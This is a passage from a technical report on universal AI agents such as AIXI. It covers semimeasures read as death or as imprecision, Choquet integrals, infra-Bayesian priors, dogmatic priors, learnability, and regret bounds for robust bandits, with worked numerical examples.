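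A clear margin between the best policies and the rest gives some protection against approximation error. Suppose the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, $\kappa$ is at most 10 for all of them, and every policy that isn't optimal is worth at least 0.1 less than the best. Suwandi's bound then guarantees that planning with the approximation still finds a best policy if $\eta$ is below about 0.0007 bits. His results cover finite episodes and environments whose probabilities sum to one, so they don't yet apply to AIXI in its original form. They also compare the agent with the best policy under the exact mixture, not the best policy in the true environment, so an agent using a perfect approximation to a dogmatic prior would satisfy all these bounds and still press left for ever.

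## What changes when a universal agent's hypotheses are imprecise?

Leike and Hutter's bad priors assign weight to single environments rather than to credal sets. But many of those environments are semimeasures, whose probabilities may sum to less than one. If we treat the missing probability as imprecision, AIXI already mixes credal sets. This makes some of its values easier to approximate, but it doesn't make the agent less sensitive to its prior. An agent can even keep to a policy only because a hypothesis makes no prediction about the alternatives.

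### Why some of the probability is missing

Some of the programs that AIXI treats as hypotheses stop, or run forever without producing any more observations or rewards. Anyone who wants to approximate the mixture from below has to include these programs, even though leaving them out would be simpler. The reason, given in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), is that no algorithm can determine which programs have probabilities that always sum to one.

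Meulemans and colleagues describe a semimeasure $\nu$ as the distribution of a random string that may be finite or infinite, where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that the string begins with $x$. The probability that it stops right after $x$ is the semimeasure loss:

$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_a\nu(xa).$$

In Wyeth and Hutter's simplest example, a program outputs nothing with probability 1/2, and otherwise outputs an endless series of fair coin tosses. The first bit is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/4, so half the probability is missing at the first bit and no more is lost after that.

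Leike and Hutter call semimeasures a technical trick and say that the interpretation of the missing probability doesn't matter. This is true for their theorems, which set rewards between 0 and 1. With other rewards and utilities, the agent has to assign some value to the missing probability, and which value seems right depends on the interpretation.

### Death, or no prediction?

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent never acts again if no further observation arrives, because a policy chooses each action in response to a history that ends with an observation. They prove that, for a value-maximizing agent, dying in this way is equivalent to entering a state where every later reward is 0.

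Death therefore has a value of 0, although nobody chose that number. This is the lowest possible value if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the highest if the designers subtract 1 from every reward. An agent that knows it can earn 0.5 per step by staying alive prefers to live under the original rewards. After the subtraction, staying alive is worth −0.5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death. If the probabilities summed to one, subtracting a constant from every reward would never change which policy is best.

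Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI's estimated chance of dying on its actual history goes to zero, whatever the true risk, because each observation counts against hypotheses that predicted death. But AIXI can still expect death from actions it hasn't tried.

The other reading is that the program has failed to make a prediction. Wyeth and Hutter find this reading at least as natural, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real risk of death. A program might stop after a harmless history because that history is easy to specify. A program could also model the agent's destruction without stopping, for instance by producing blank observations forever.

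### The core of a semimeasure

If a program has merely failed to predict, any continuation is possible. Wyeth and Hutter represent this with the core of the semimeasure $\nu$, which is the credal set of all distributions $p$ with $p(A)\ge\nu(A)$ for every event $A$. Here $\nu(A)$ includes the probability of stopping after a history only if every continuation of that history lies in $A$. This is Dempster's formula again, with each unfinished history treated as a hypothesis that specifies only a set containing the outcome.

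Suppose a program makes the next observation red with probability 0.5 and black with probability 0.3, and produces nothing with probability 0.2. The core contains every distribution that divides the missing 0.2 between the two colours, so the chance of red lies between 0.5 and 0.7. A payoff of 10 on red and 4 on black has its lowest expected value when the chance of red is 0.5, so its lower expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

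The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, gives the same number without a search through the set. For a payoff $f$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db.$$

In the example, the payoff is certain to be at least 4, and it reaches 10 with a lower probability of 0.5. The integral is therefore $4\times 1+6\times 0.5=7$. A theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler guarantees that the two calculations agree for every bounded payoff and every semimeasure of this kind:

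$$\oint f\,d\nu=\min_{p\in\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}E_p(f).$$

An agent that maximizes the Choquet integral therefore follows the maximin rule. On the death reading, which assigns 0 to dying, the same payoff would be worth only 6.2. The agent could also normalize the probabilities, rescaling them to sum to one. The chance of red would then be $0.5/0.8=0.625$, and the payoff would be worth 7.75.

### When the usual value returns

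Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of AIXI's discounted rewards equals AIXI's usual value if the set of possible rewards is finite, includes 0, and has no negative members. The worst continuation of an unfinished history then has a reward of 0 at every step, and under the death reading, all rewards after the history ends are also 0.

Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment is an example where 0 isn't a possible reward. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the history stops before the reward arrives. Successive rewards have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They give the values on the death reading and note that the Choquet integral for always taking action 2 is higher; the other figures follow from the definitions.

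| Policy | Death reading | Worst case, rewards 1 or 2 | Worst case, rewards 0, 1 or 2 | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

If an unfinished history is interpreted as death, action 1 is better. If the agent instead assumes the worst and every possible reward is at least 1, action 2 is better, because even an unfinished history continues with rewards of 1. Adding 0 to the possible rewards makes action 1 better again, even though the environment never predicts a reward of 0.

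The imprecise reading removes the problem Martin and colleagues found. Adding a constant to a payoff adds the same constant to its lower expectation, so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the worst continuation along with everything else, and the ranking of policies stays the same. But the agent's choice now depends on the smallest reward its designers allow for, whereas on the death reading it depended on where they placed zero.

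### AIXI as a mixture of credal sets

A lemma in the same paper connects the Choquet integral with ordinary probability. Let $P_\nu$ be the distribution over finite and infinite histories that the program produces. For an infinite history, let $\underline f$ equal the payoff $f$. For a finite one, let it be the payoff of the worst possible continuation, or the limit that the payoffs approach if there is no exact worst. The lemma states that, for payoffs that are never negative,

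$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int \underline f\,dP_\nu.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected value, and ordinary expected values average in the usual way. Let $\xi$ be AIXI's mixture, with weights $w_\nu$ rescaled to sum to one. The chance that the mixture stops after a given history is the weighted average of the chances that its programs do, so $P_\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu P_\nu$. For any bounded payoff, it follows that

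$$\oint f\,d\xi=\sum_\nu w_\nu\int\underline f\,dP_\nu=\sum_\nu w_\nu\min_{p\in\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}E_p(f).$$

This is expectation-based mixing. Set-based mixing gives the same values, so AIXI's mixture is a weighted mixture of the programs' cores. The calculation holds for each policy separately. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the policies, because it multiplies all their values by the same positive number.

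With rewards between 0 and 1, AIXI behaves exactly like an agent that averages over programs and assumes the worst about whatever each program leaves open. Wyeth found this combination puzzling in Kosoy's theory.

### A value that a program can approach from below

Assuming the worst also makes the value easier to approximate. Suppose that after running the red-and-black program for an hour, we have confirmed a probability of 0.3 for red and 0.2 for black. Nobody can tell whether the remaining 0.5 will ever become a prediction. If we count it at the worst payoff, 4, we estimate the value as $4+6\times0.3=5.8$. Later, the confirmed probabilities reach 0.5 and 0.3, and the estimate rises to 7. The estimate can never fall, because each new prediction replaces a worst case with something at least as good.

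If stopping had its own utility, say 20, the estimate would be 13.8 after the first hour and later fall to 10.2. The early estimate isn't a lower bound on the true value, because some of the probability it counts as stopping is later assigned to a prediction.

Wyeth and Hutter prove a general version for utilities that are nonnegative, continuous, and can be approximated from below by a program. Continuous means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility as closely as desired. If a program can also approximate the probabilities of histories from below, then a program can approximate from below both the lower expectation of a policy and the best value that any policy achieves. The estimates converge, but nobody can tell from them how much further they will rise.

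The continuity condition also ensures that a best policy exists. Without it, there may be none. For example, suppose an agent doesn't discount the future, and its only reward is $1-1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. Pressing one step later is always better, but never pressing earns nothing.

The practical gain is modest, because Leike and Hutter's method for approximating AIXI needs only a weaker property, so the new result doesn't directly improve it. Also, probabilities that can be approximated from below often no longer can be after conditioning on evidence. The agent can get around this by using the unconditioned probabilities and comparing values only over histories that begin with what it has observed.

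### Imprecision without pessimism

Treating the missing probability as imprecise doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst about it. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge this, and suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalize instead. The most common proposal, due to Solomonoff, ignores the programs that make no prediction at a given step and rescales the rest:

$$\nu_{\mathrm{norm}}(xa)=\nu_{\mathrm{norm}}(x)\,\frac{\nu(xa)}{\sum_b\nu(xb)}.$$

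Normalizing the universal mixture improves prediction. The normalized predictor always learns the rule that each even bit copies the one before, even if an adversary chooses the odd bits, while the unnormalized predictor does not always learn it.

But there are several ways to normalize. Suppose the red-and-black program and a second program each have a weight of one half, and the second gives red a probability of 0.2 and black 0.8. The mixture assigns 0.35 to red and 0.55 to black, and normalizing it gives red a 39% chance. Normalizing each program before averaging gives 41%. Neither order is obviously right, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that there is a canonical method. With Solomonoff's method, the mixture also can no longer be approximated from below.

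The universal prior gives some weight to environments that behave normally until some simple history and then produce the worst possible observations, because a short program can do this. A program that produces the best possible observations instead should be about as short, so this is no more a reason for pessimism than for optimism. The case for maximin therefore still depends on the guarantee it provides.

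### Universal priors over richer hypotheses

The core of a semimeasure is a limited kind of credal set, because a program can stop predicting but can't skip a bit and then resume. The copying rule places no constraint on the first bit. A program that doesn't predict that bit has to stop before it, so it makes no prediction about any of the even bits. To include such rules, a universal prior needs hypotheses that can skip some bits and still predict later ones.

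Kosoy has proposed priors of this kind, and *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, an article that develops her idea, describes two ways to construct them. One uses programs that can consult an oracle, which supplies answers the program doesn't have to compute. Each possible oracle turns the program into an ordinary environment, and the hypothesis is the closed convex hull of these environments. For example, a program that takes its odd bits from the oracle and copies each one to the next even position expresses the copying rule. The prior gives shorter programs more weight, as AIXI's does, and a translator between two universal oracle machines should again limit how much changing the machine can alter each weight.

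The other way is to write hypotheses as sentences in a logic whose predicates stand for sets of distributions. "And" takes the intersection of two sets, and "or" takes the convex hull of their union. The sentences describe hidden states, the observations they produce, and the credal set of next states for each action. In an example adapted from the article, a two-state system switches state at every step, but each switch may fail with probability up to 0.1. If the agent never learns which state the system is in, its uncertainty grows. The chance that the system is where perfect switching would put it could be as low as 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. The weight of a set of sentences falls by roughly half for each extra bit of length.

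The logical version is unfinished. The article's attempts to give the full, higher-order logic a consistent meaning failed, partly because "and" is discontinuous. Suppose one hypothesis puts a quantity at exactly 0 and another puts it at exactly $1/n$. Joining them with "and" gives a contradiction however large $n$ is, but in the limit they are the same hypothesis, so the contradiction disappears. A simpler version restricted to finite sets works and covers all the article's examples.

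A set of sentences can also have no model, meaning that nothing satisfies it, and the prior should exclude such a set. If a set has several models that make different predictions, the article proposes either excluding it from the prior or combining the models into one imprecise hypothesis by taking the convex hull of their predictions.

The choice of notation may matter even more here than the choice of machine for AIXI. Kosoy recommends letting hypotheses define abbreviations for repeated expressions, because writing them out in full can make a description exponentially longer. With ten abbreviations, each standing for two copies of the previous one, a short description expands to 1,024 copies of the original expression. If each copy takes at least one bit, the expanded version has a weight of at most $2^{-1024}$. Switching between universal machines changes a hypothesis's weight by at most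 a fixed factor, set by the length of a translator, whereas removing abbreviations from a logic can change it by a factor that grows with the hypothesis.

### Which bad priors carry over

A precise environment is a credal set with one member, so allowing imprecise hypotheses can't remove the problems that precise ones cause. An agent can still put 99.9% of its weight on one badly chosen environment and spread the rest over every imprecise hypothesis in its class. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, each policy's value is then within 0.001 of its value in that environment.

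Leike and Hutter's construction of a dogmatic prior also works in the same way if a full-support mixture $\Lambda$ of imprecise hypotheses replaces the universal mixture. At the first step, the agent follows the chosen policy $\pi$ whenever $v$, the lower expectation of $\pi$ under $\Lambda$, is above the threshold $\varepsilon$. If $\Lambda$ is too complex to be part of a hypothesis, the designer can use Leike's version with paired copies instead.

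The same result holds later in the agent's life if the agent uses the infra-Bayesian update and sets the off-event utility to what $\pi$ would have earned. $\Lambda$ and its punishing counterpart are identical on everything that can happen under $\pi$, so the update multiplies both weights by the same factor. The only change from the precise case is that $v$ is now a worst-case value, which is often smaller, so the prior may need a smaller $\varepsilon$ to keep the agent following $\pi$.

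The indifference prior carries over only in part to imprecise hypotheses. With precise environments, it gives every policy the same value by putting equal weight on versions of each environment with the actions swapped. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and an imprecise hypothesis leaves open which is which. Swapping the buttons doesn't change this hypothesis. Each button has a lower expectation of 0, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them has a lower expectation of one half, provided that nothing in the environment can predict the toss. A full-support prior gives this hypothesis some weight, and under every other hypothesis the toss is worth at least the average of the two buttons. The agent therefore strictly prefers to hedge by tossing the coin, though it is still indifferent between the two buttons. A Bayesian with the same kind of prior over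 precise environments would be indifferent among all three options.

### A hypothesis that covers only one policy

Imprecision can also make an agent dogmatic when no hypothesis predicts punishment. In an example constructed for this report, one hypothesis guarantees a value of 0.6 for following a certain policy and makes no prediction about deviating from it. A second hypothesis gives 0.6 for following and 0.9 for deviating. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so deviating has a lower expectation of 0 under the first hypothesis. If the first hypothesis has weight $w$, following is worth 0.6 and deviating is worth $0.9(1-w)$.

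| Weight on the incomplete hypothesis | Follow | Deviate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Deviate |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Either |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Follow |

When the incomplete hypothesis has a weight above one third, the agent follows the policy. It does so even though no hypothesis predicts that deviating will go badly, and the only one that makes any prediction about deviating implies that the agent should deviate. The incomplete hypothesis has the same effect as one that predicts a reward of 0 after every deviation.

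The value of deviating still changes gradually with the weight, and the $2\delta$ bound still holds, but the kind of prior that can cause trouble changes. With precise hypotheses, a program that punishes deviation and one that rewards it might roughly cancel out. Suppose each has a weight of 0.2, the rival has the remaining 0.6, and deviating is worth 0 under the punishing program and 1 under the rewarding one. Deviating is then worth 0.74 overall, and the agent deviates. If the incomplete hypothesis has the 0.4 instead, deviating is worth 0.54, and the agent does not deviate. A maximin agent assumes the worst wherever a hypothesis makes no prediction, so nothing offsets the low value as the rewarding program did.

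A hypothesis that makes no prediction about either option has no such effect. It adds nothing to the value of either, just like a disaster in which every action is worth 0, so their order stays the same. A hypothesis that covers only following and another that covers only deviating partly offset each other. If each has weight 0.5 and they guarantee 0.6 and 0.9 respectively, following is worth 0.3 and deviating 0.45. The bias appears when the prior gives more weight to predictions about one option than about the other.

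A simplicity prior can easily do this. In the logical version, leaving out the sentences about an action makes a hypothesis shorter, but its description then allows several models. If the prior combines those models into one hypothesis, the shorter version can gain weight by making no prediction about that action. Suppose the results of following take 10 bits fewer to describe than the results of deviating. A hypothesis that covers only following has about a thousand times the weight of one that covers only deviating, and the agent may follow just because that policy's results are easier to describe. Excluding descriptions with several conflicting models would remove these hypotheses, but also some genuine statements of ignorance.

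AIXI's ordinary class already contains hypotheses of this kind, because a program can produce rewards as long as the agent follows a policy and then stop at the first deviation. With rewards between 0 and 1, both the death reading and the worst-case reading give deviation a value of 0. Normalizing removes this effect, because only the rival still makes predictions after a deviation, so deviating is worth 0.9 whatever the weights. But this means that even if the rival's weight is one in a million, the agent relies entirely on it after a deviation, despite considering it almost certainly false.

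## Does learning remove the dependence on the prior?

A dogmatic prior stops AIXI from gathering the evidence that would correct it. But many agents can try an action, see that it goes badly and go back to what they were doing. If an agent can recover from every mistake, experience eventually makes its prior irrelevant, provided that it plans far enough ahead, although how far ahead it must plan still depends on the prior.

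### Regret under an imprecise hypothesis

Let $v_i(\pi)$ be, as before, the lower expectation of policy $\pi$ under hypothesis $i$, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The policy's regret under that hypothesis is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}v_i(\pi')-v_i(\pi).$$

This compares the agent with one that knows which hypothesis is true but not which distribution in the credal set is right. The comparison is more lenient than the minimax regret rule's, which uses the best action for each distribution. In the original urn example, the bet on red guarantees 0.2 under $H_1$ and 0.5 under $H_2$, and the safe act pays 0.32. Under $H_1$, the safe act had a regret of up to 0.28 by the minimax regret rule, but here it has none, because the bet on red guarantees only 0.2.

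An agent with several hypotheses can average these regrets by its prior weights or look only at the largest one.

| Choice | Regret under $H_1$ | Regret under $H_2$ | Average, equal weights | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 0.12 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Safe act | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Bet with probability 0.6, otherwise safe act | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 |

Minimizing the average is the same as choosing the best policy in the weighted mixture, since

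$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Reg}_i(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\max_{\pi'}v_i(\pi')-V_w(\pi)$$

and the first sum on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. Worst-case regret needs no weights, and here it favours randomizing.

### When can an agent learn a class of hypotheses?

An agent can't learn anything useful from an urn if it bets only once. Suppose instead that it receives a reward $r_t$ at every step $t=0,1,2,\dots$ and its utility is

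$$U_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The agent then looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so $\gamma=0.99$ corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps.

A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a policy for each $\gamma$ such that the regret under every hypothesis in the class goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The policy can depend on $\gamma$, but it has to be the same whichever hypothesis is true.

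In the example at the end of the previous section, the incomplete hypothesis guaranteed a reward of 0.6 for following a certain policy and made no prediction about deviating, while its rival gave 0.6 for following and 0.9 for deviating. Suppose the agent now makes this choice at every step, and the incomplete hypothesis guarantees 0.6 for following even if the agent has deviated before. The agent can deviate until it gets a reward other than 0.9, then follow from then on. Under the rival, it earns 0.9 forever and has no regret. Under the incomplete hypothesis, it gets at worst 0 at the first step and 0.6 at every later one, for a regret of $0.6(1-\gamma)$. This goes to zero as $\gamma \to 1$, so the class is learnable.

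### Any full-support prior learns a learnable class

An infra-Bayesian theorem establishes that if a countable class of hypotheses is learnable, meaning that some family of policies learns it, then policies that are optimal for any full-support prior also learn it. An agent therefore doesn't have to find that family. It can choose any prior that gives every hypothesis positive weight and follow the policies that are optimal for it.

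The proof has three steps:

1. Take the policies that learn the class and consider their average regret under the prior. For any $\varepsilon>0$, some finite list of hypotheses has all but $\varepsilon/2$ of the weight. The rest add at most $\varepsilon/2$ to the average, because regret never exceeds 1. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis on the list is below $\varepsilon/2$. The average is then below $\varepsilon$, so it goes to zero.
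2. The optimal policy for the prior has the lowest average regret of all policies, so its average goes to zero too.
3. Regret is never negative, so no single term $w_i\,\mathrm{Reg}_i$ can exceed the average. Since $w_i$ is positive and doesn't change with $\gamma$, the regret under each hypothesis must go to zero.

Nothing in the argument depends on whether the hypotheses are precise. (Infra-Bayesian texts call a full-support prior "non-dogmatic", which is confusing, because Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior has full support as well.)

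In the example, let $w$ be the weight on the incomplete hypothesis. Compared with always following, trying the alternative gains $0.3(1-w)$ from the rival and loses $0.6(1-\gamma)w$ from the incomplete hypothesis. The agent therefore tries it if $1-\gamma$ is below $(1-w)/2w$.

| Weight on the incomplete hypothesis | Horizon beyond which the agent tries deviating |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps |
| 0.9 | 18 steps |
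| 0.99 | 198 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,998 steps |

When deviating was a single, final choice, any weight above one third made the agent follow, but now no weight below 1 is enough to make it follow at every horizon.

### What the prior still controls

The theorem describes a limit over a series of agents, one for each $\gamma$. An agent with a fixed horizon has only the earlier bound, which is the average regret divided by the hypothesis's weight $w_i$. If the average regret is 0.01, the regret under a hypothesis of weight 0.5 is at most 0.02. Under a hypothesis of weight 0.001, the bound is 10, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1. For the bound to guarantee a regret of at most 0.05 under that hypothesis, the average regret would have to fall to 0.00005.

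How long this takes depends on how fast the average falls. If the average is $1/\sqrt T$ for a horizon of $T$ steps, the bound reaches 0.05 after 40,000 steps for a hypothesis of weight 0.1 and after 400 million steps for one of weight 0.001. Under a universal prior, each extra bit of program length halves the weight and so quadruples the horizon needed to reach the same bound. Switching to a machine on which the program is ten bits longer multiplies that horizon by about a million.

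These figures come from an upper bound, and an agent can do better. In the table above, the horizon grows only in inverse proportion to the rival's weight. It must still grow somewhat, because an agent with a weight of 0.999 on the incomplete hypothesis and a horizon of 1,000 steps will never find out that it could have had 0.9.

The weights also have to stay fixed as the horizon grows. The Thompson sampler described earlier gave each risky arm a probability of $1/T^2$ of being good, so a longer horizon made it less likely to explore. The third step of the proof fails for a prior like that because $w_i$ shrinks along with the average.

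When two agents learn a class from different full-support priors, the values of their policies both approach the best guarantee under every hypothesis. The agents can still take different actions as they learn, and may continue to differ wherever several actions carry the same guarantee.

### Why this doesn't rescue AIXI

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, even though AIXI's prior has full support, because AIXI's class isn't learnable. The two buttons show this. Left always gives 0.5, while right gives 1 in the ordinary environment and ends all reward in the trap.

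Until the agent first presses the right button, it sees the same things in both environments, so it must behave the same way in both. Let $D$ be the average share of the discounted total that falls on the steps from that first press onwards. In the trap, the agent loses all its reward on those steps, so its regret is $0.5D$. In the ordinary environment, it earns only 0.5 on each step before the press, so its regret is at least $0.5(1-D)$. The two regrets add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is at least 0.25, for every policy and every $\gamma$.

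A longer horizon raises the loss from falling into the trap as much as it raises the value of finding the better button, so it doesn't help. Adding hypotheses can't help either, because a policy that learned the larger class would also have to learn these two.

In the trap bandit from Aryal and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a disaster carries a penalty of 1,000 but doesn't affect later pulls, so over enough pulls an agent can risk a disaster to find out which world it is in.

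Imprecision can make a class learnable, though not in a way that helps much. If the agent merges the two environments into one credal set, no policy guarantees more than 0.5, and pressing left forever has no regret. The agent meets this lower standard without learning anything about the right button. If it adds the ordinary environment back as a separate hypothesis, the class is unlearnable again.

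### Guarantees that need no prior

Another approach is to drop the weights and look for an algorithm whose worst-case regret over the whole class is small. The results so far concern repeated decisions. In each of $T$ rounds the agent picks an arm, and nature then picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm. Nature's choice can depend on the arm and on everything that has happened so far. The agent sees an outcome, which may contain more than its reward. If $v_i(x)$ is the lower expectation of arm $x$, the agent's regret over the $T$ rounds is

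$$T\max_x v_i(x)-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big],$$

with nature behaving as badly as hypothesis $i$ allows. This is a total, so the agent is learning if it grows more slowly than $T$.

Kosoy proves such a bound for linear imprecise bandits, under four assumptions:

- A credal set restricts only the average outcome, and the agent can add features such as squares to the outcome if it wants to restrict more.
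- The restrictions are linear equations. Simple cases with inequalities, such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.6", often turn out to have poor regret bounds.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too steeply.
- A vector with finitely many components describes each hypothesis, and the equations depend on it linearly.

In one of her examples, a doctor chooses a patient's doses every month. The probabilities of two symptoms depend on the doses and on a few unknown facts about the patient, while a third symptom follows no rule that the doctor can state. There are infinitely many possible doses, but the bound doesn't depend on the number of arms.

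The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each one. Among the hypotheses that the data haven't ruled out, it finds the one whose best arm has the highest guaranteed reward, and plays that arm. Suppose one hypothesis guarantees 0.7 from the first arm and another guarantees 0.6 from the second. The algorithm plays the first arm. If that arm averages 0.7 or more, the algorithm has no regret whichever hypothesis is true. If the arm averages clearly less, the algorithm can discard the first hypothesis.

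Optimism is safe here because a bad round doesn't change what the agent can earn in the next one. With the two buttons, an agent following the same rule would press right immediately, and in the trap environment it would lose everything.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to a much wider range of problems, including some in which the agent moves through a series of states. They treat each episode as one round, with the agent's policy for the episode as the "arm" and everything that happens in the episode as the outcome. Their main example is a robust Markov decision process, in which each state and action has a credal set of distributions over next states and rewards instead of a single distribution. They assume that nature has at least one permitted way of behaving under which the expected reward for the rest of an episode never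 exceeds 1.

They also ask which classes allow regret to grow no faster than $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1. This is stricter than the notion of learnability above, because the rate must hold across the whole class. Whether a class allows such a rate depends on how much reward the agent must risk when several hypotheses are hard to tell apart from its current forecast. Their algorithm achieves one if that amount shrinks at least as fast as some power of the difference between the hypotheses and the forecast, and the forecasting errors grow slowly enough. No algorithm can achieve one if the amount shrinks more slowly than every power of that difference.

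Weights reappear inside the algorithm, which forecasts by running a prediction market. Each hypothesis in a finite class is a bettor, and a bettor whose hypothesis is true profits whenever the market's forecast is far from what that hypothesis allows. The market sets its odds so that total wealth stays constant, which limits how much a bettor can win and therefore how wrong the forecasts can be. One half of the initial wealth goes to a bettor that profits when the market expects too much reward, and the hypotheses share almost all the rest equally. With $n$ hypotheses, the total forecasting error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

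$$\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$, this is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million. Under equal weights, the factor $1/w_i$ in the earlier bound would grow a thousandfold over the same range. The comparison isn't exact, because forecasting error is only part of regret. But it suggests that a small weight increases regret less when the agent explores for the sake of every hypothesis than when it explores only as much as its prior makes worthwhile.

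### The cost of computing

Neither of these papers shows that its algorithm can run in reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) does so for a special case. The set of arms and the set of outcomes are both balls, the reward is linear in both the arm and the outcome, and each hypothesis constrains the average outcome with linear equations. The set of solutions to these equations also can't be tangent, or nearly tangent, to the outcome ball, because a tiny error in the equations could then greatly change which outcomes are possible.

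The algorithm represents what it has learned about the equations by an ellipsoid, which contains the combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. It plays the most promising arm in blocks of rounds. If a block's average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement at least doubles a quantity that can't grow very large, so the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid only a few times.

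With blocks of fixed length, total regret grows as $T^{2/3}$. Ending a block as soon as its outcomes look wrong reduces this to $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, this lowers regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ by more than logarithmic factors, because the same limit holds for ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case.

In the table, $d$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $m$ the number of equations and $R$ the size of the vectors that describe the hypotheses. $S$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the equations stay from the touching case. For episodes, $H$ is their length, $n_s$ the number of states and $n_a$ the number of actions. The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

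| Source | Problem | Regret after $T$ rounds | Polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear imprecise bandits | $\tilde O(d^2m^{5/6}RS^{-1}\sqrt T)$ | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear imprecise bandits | $\tilde O(d\,m^{1/2}RS^{-1}\sqrt T)$ | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes with finitely many states | $\tilde O(H\sqrt{n_s^3n_aT})$ | Not shown |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear bandits on balls | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$, times a polynomial in the dimensions, $S^{-1}$ and the reward range | Yes |

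The special case is narrow, because the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones. A simplex is the natural shape when the outcome is one of several categories, such as colours. The problem is also hard if the arms fill a general polytope. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard.

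Their paper appeared only this month. They report that GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, found the improvement from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$, and that AI models drafted the proofs in the appendix, so the work would be worth checking independently.

### Regret against a guarantee

All these bounds compare the agent with what the true hypothesis guarantees, not with the best action in the environment it actually faces. Kosoy calls this a weaker notion of regret. Suppose that under the true hypothesis the first arm averages 0.6 and the second averages anything from 0.5 to 1. The best guarantee is an average of 0.6. If the second arm yields 0.9 every round, an agent that always plays the first arm has zero regret in this sense, although it averages 0.3 less per round than it would on the second.

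A learner often can't achieve low regret against the best action in hindsight, which is the stronger comparison. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem about robust decision processes in which this regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret against the guarantee avoids this exponential growth.

An agent can narrow the gap by adding hypotheses. Two imprecise hypotheses can both be true, which made prior weights hard to interpret as probabilities but isn't a problem here. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis in its class must do about as well as the highest guarantee of any true hypothesis. If the class also contains the hypothesis that the second arm averages exactly 0.9, both hypotheses are true, and the agent must eventually average close to 0.9.

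The agent gets this benefit only for regularities included in its hypotheses. If the second arm's average instead moves between 0.8 and 1 in a way that no hypothesis describes, the added hypothesis is false and the agent's guarantee returns to 0.6.
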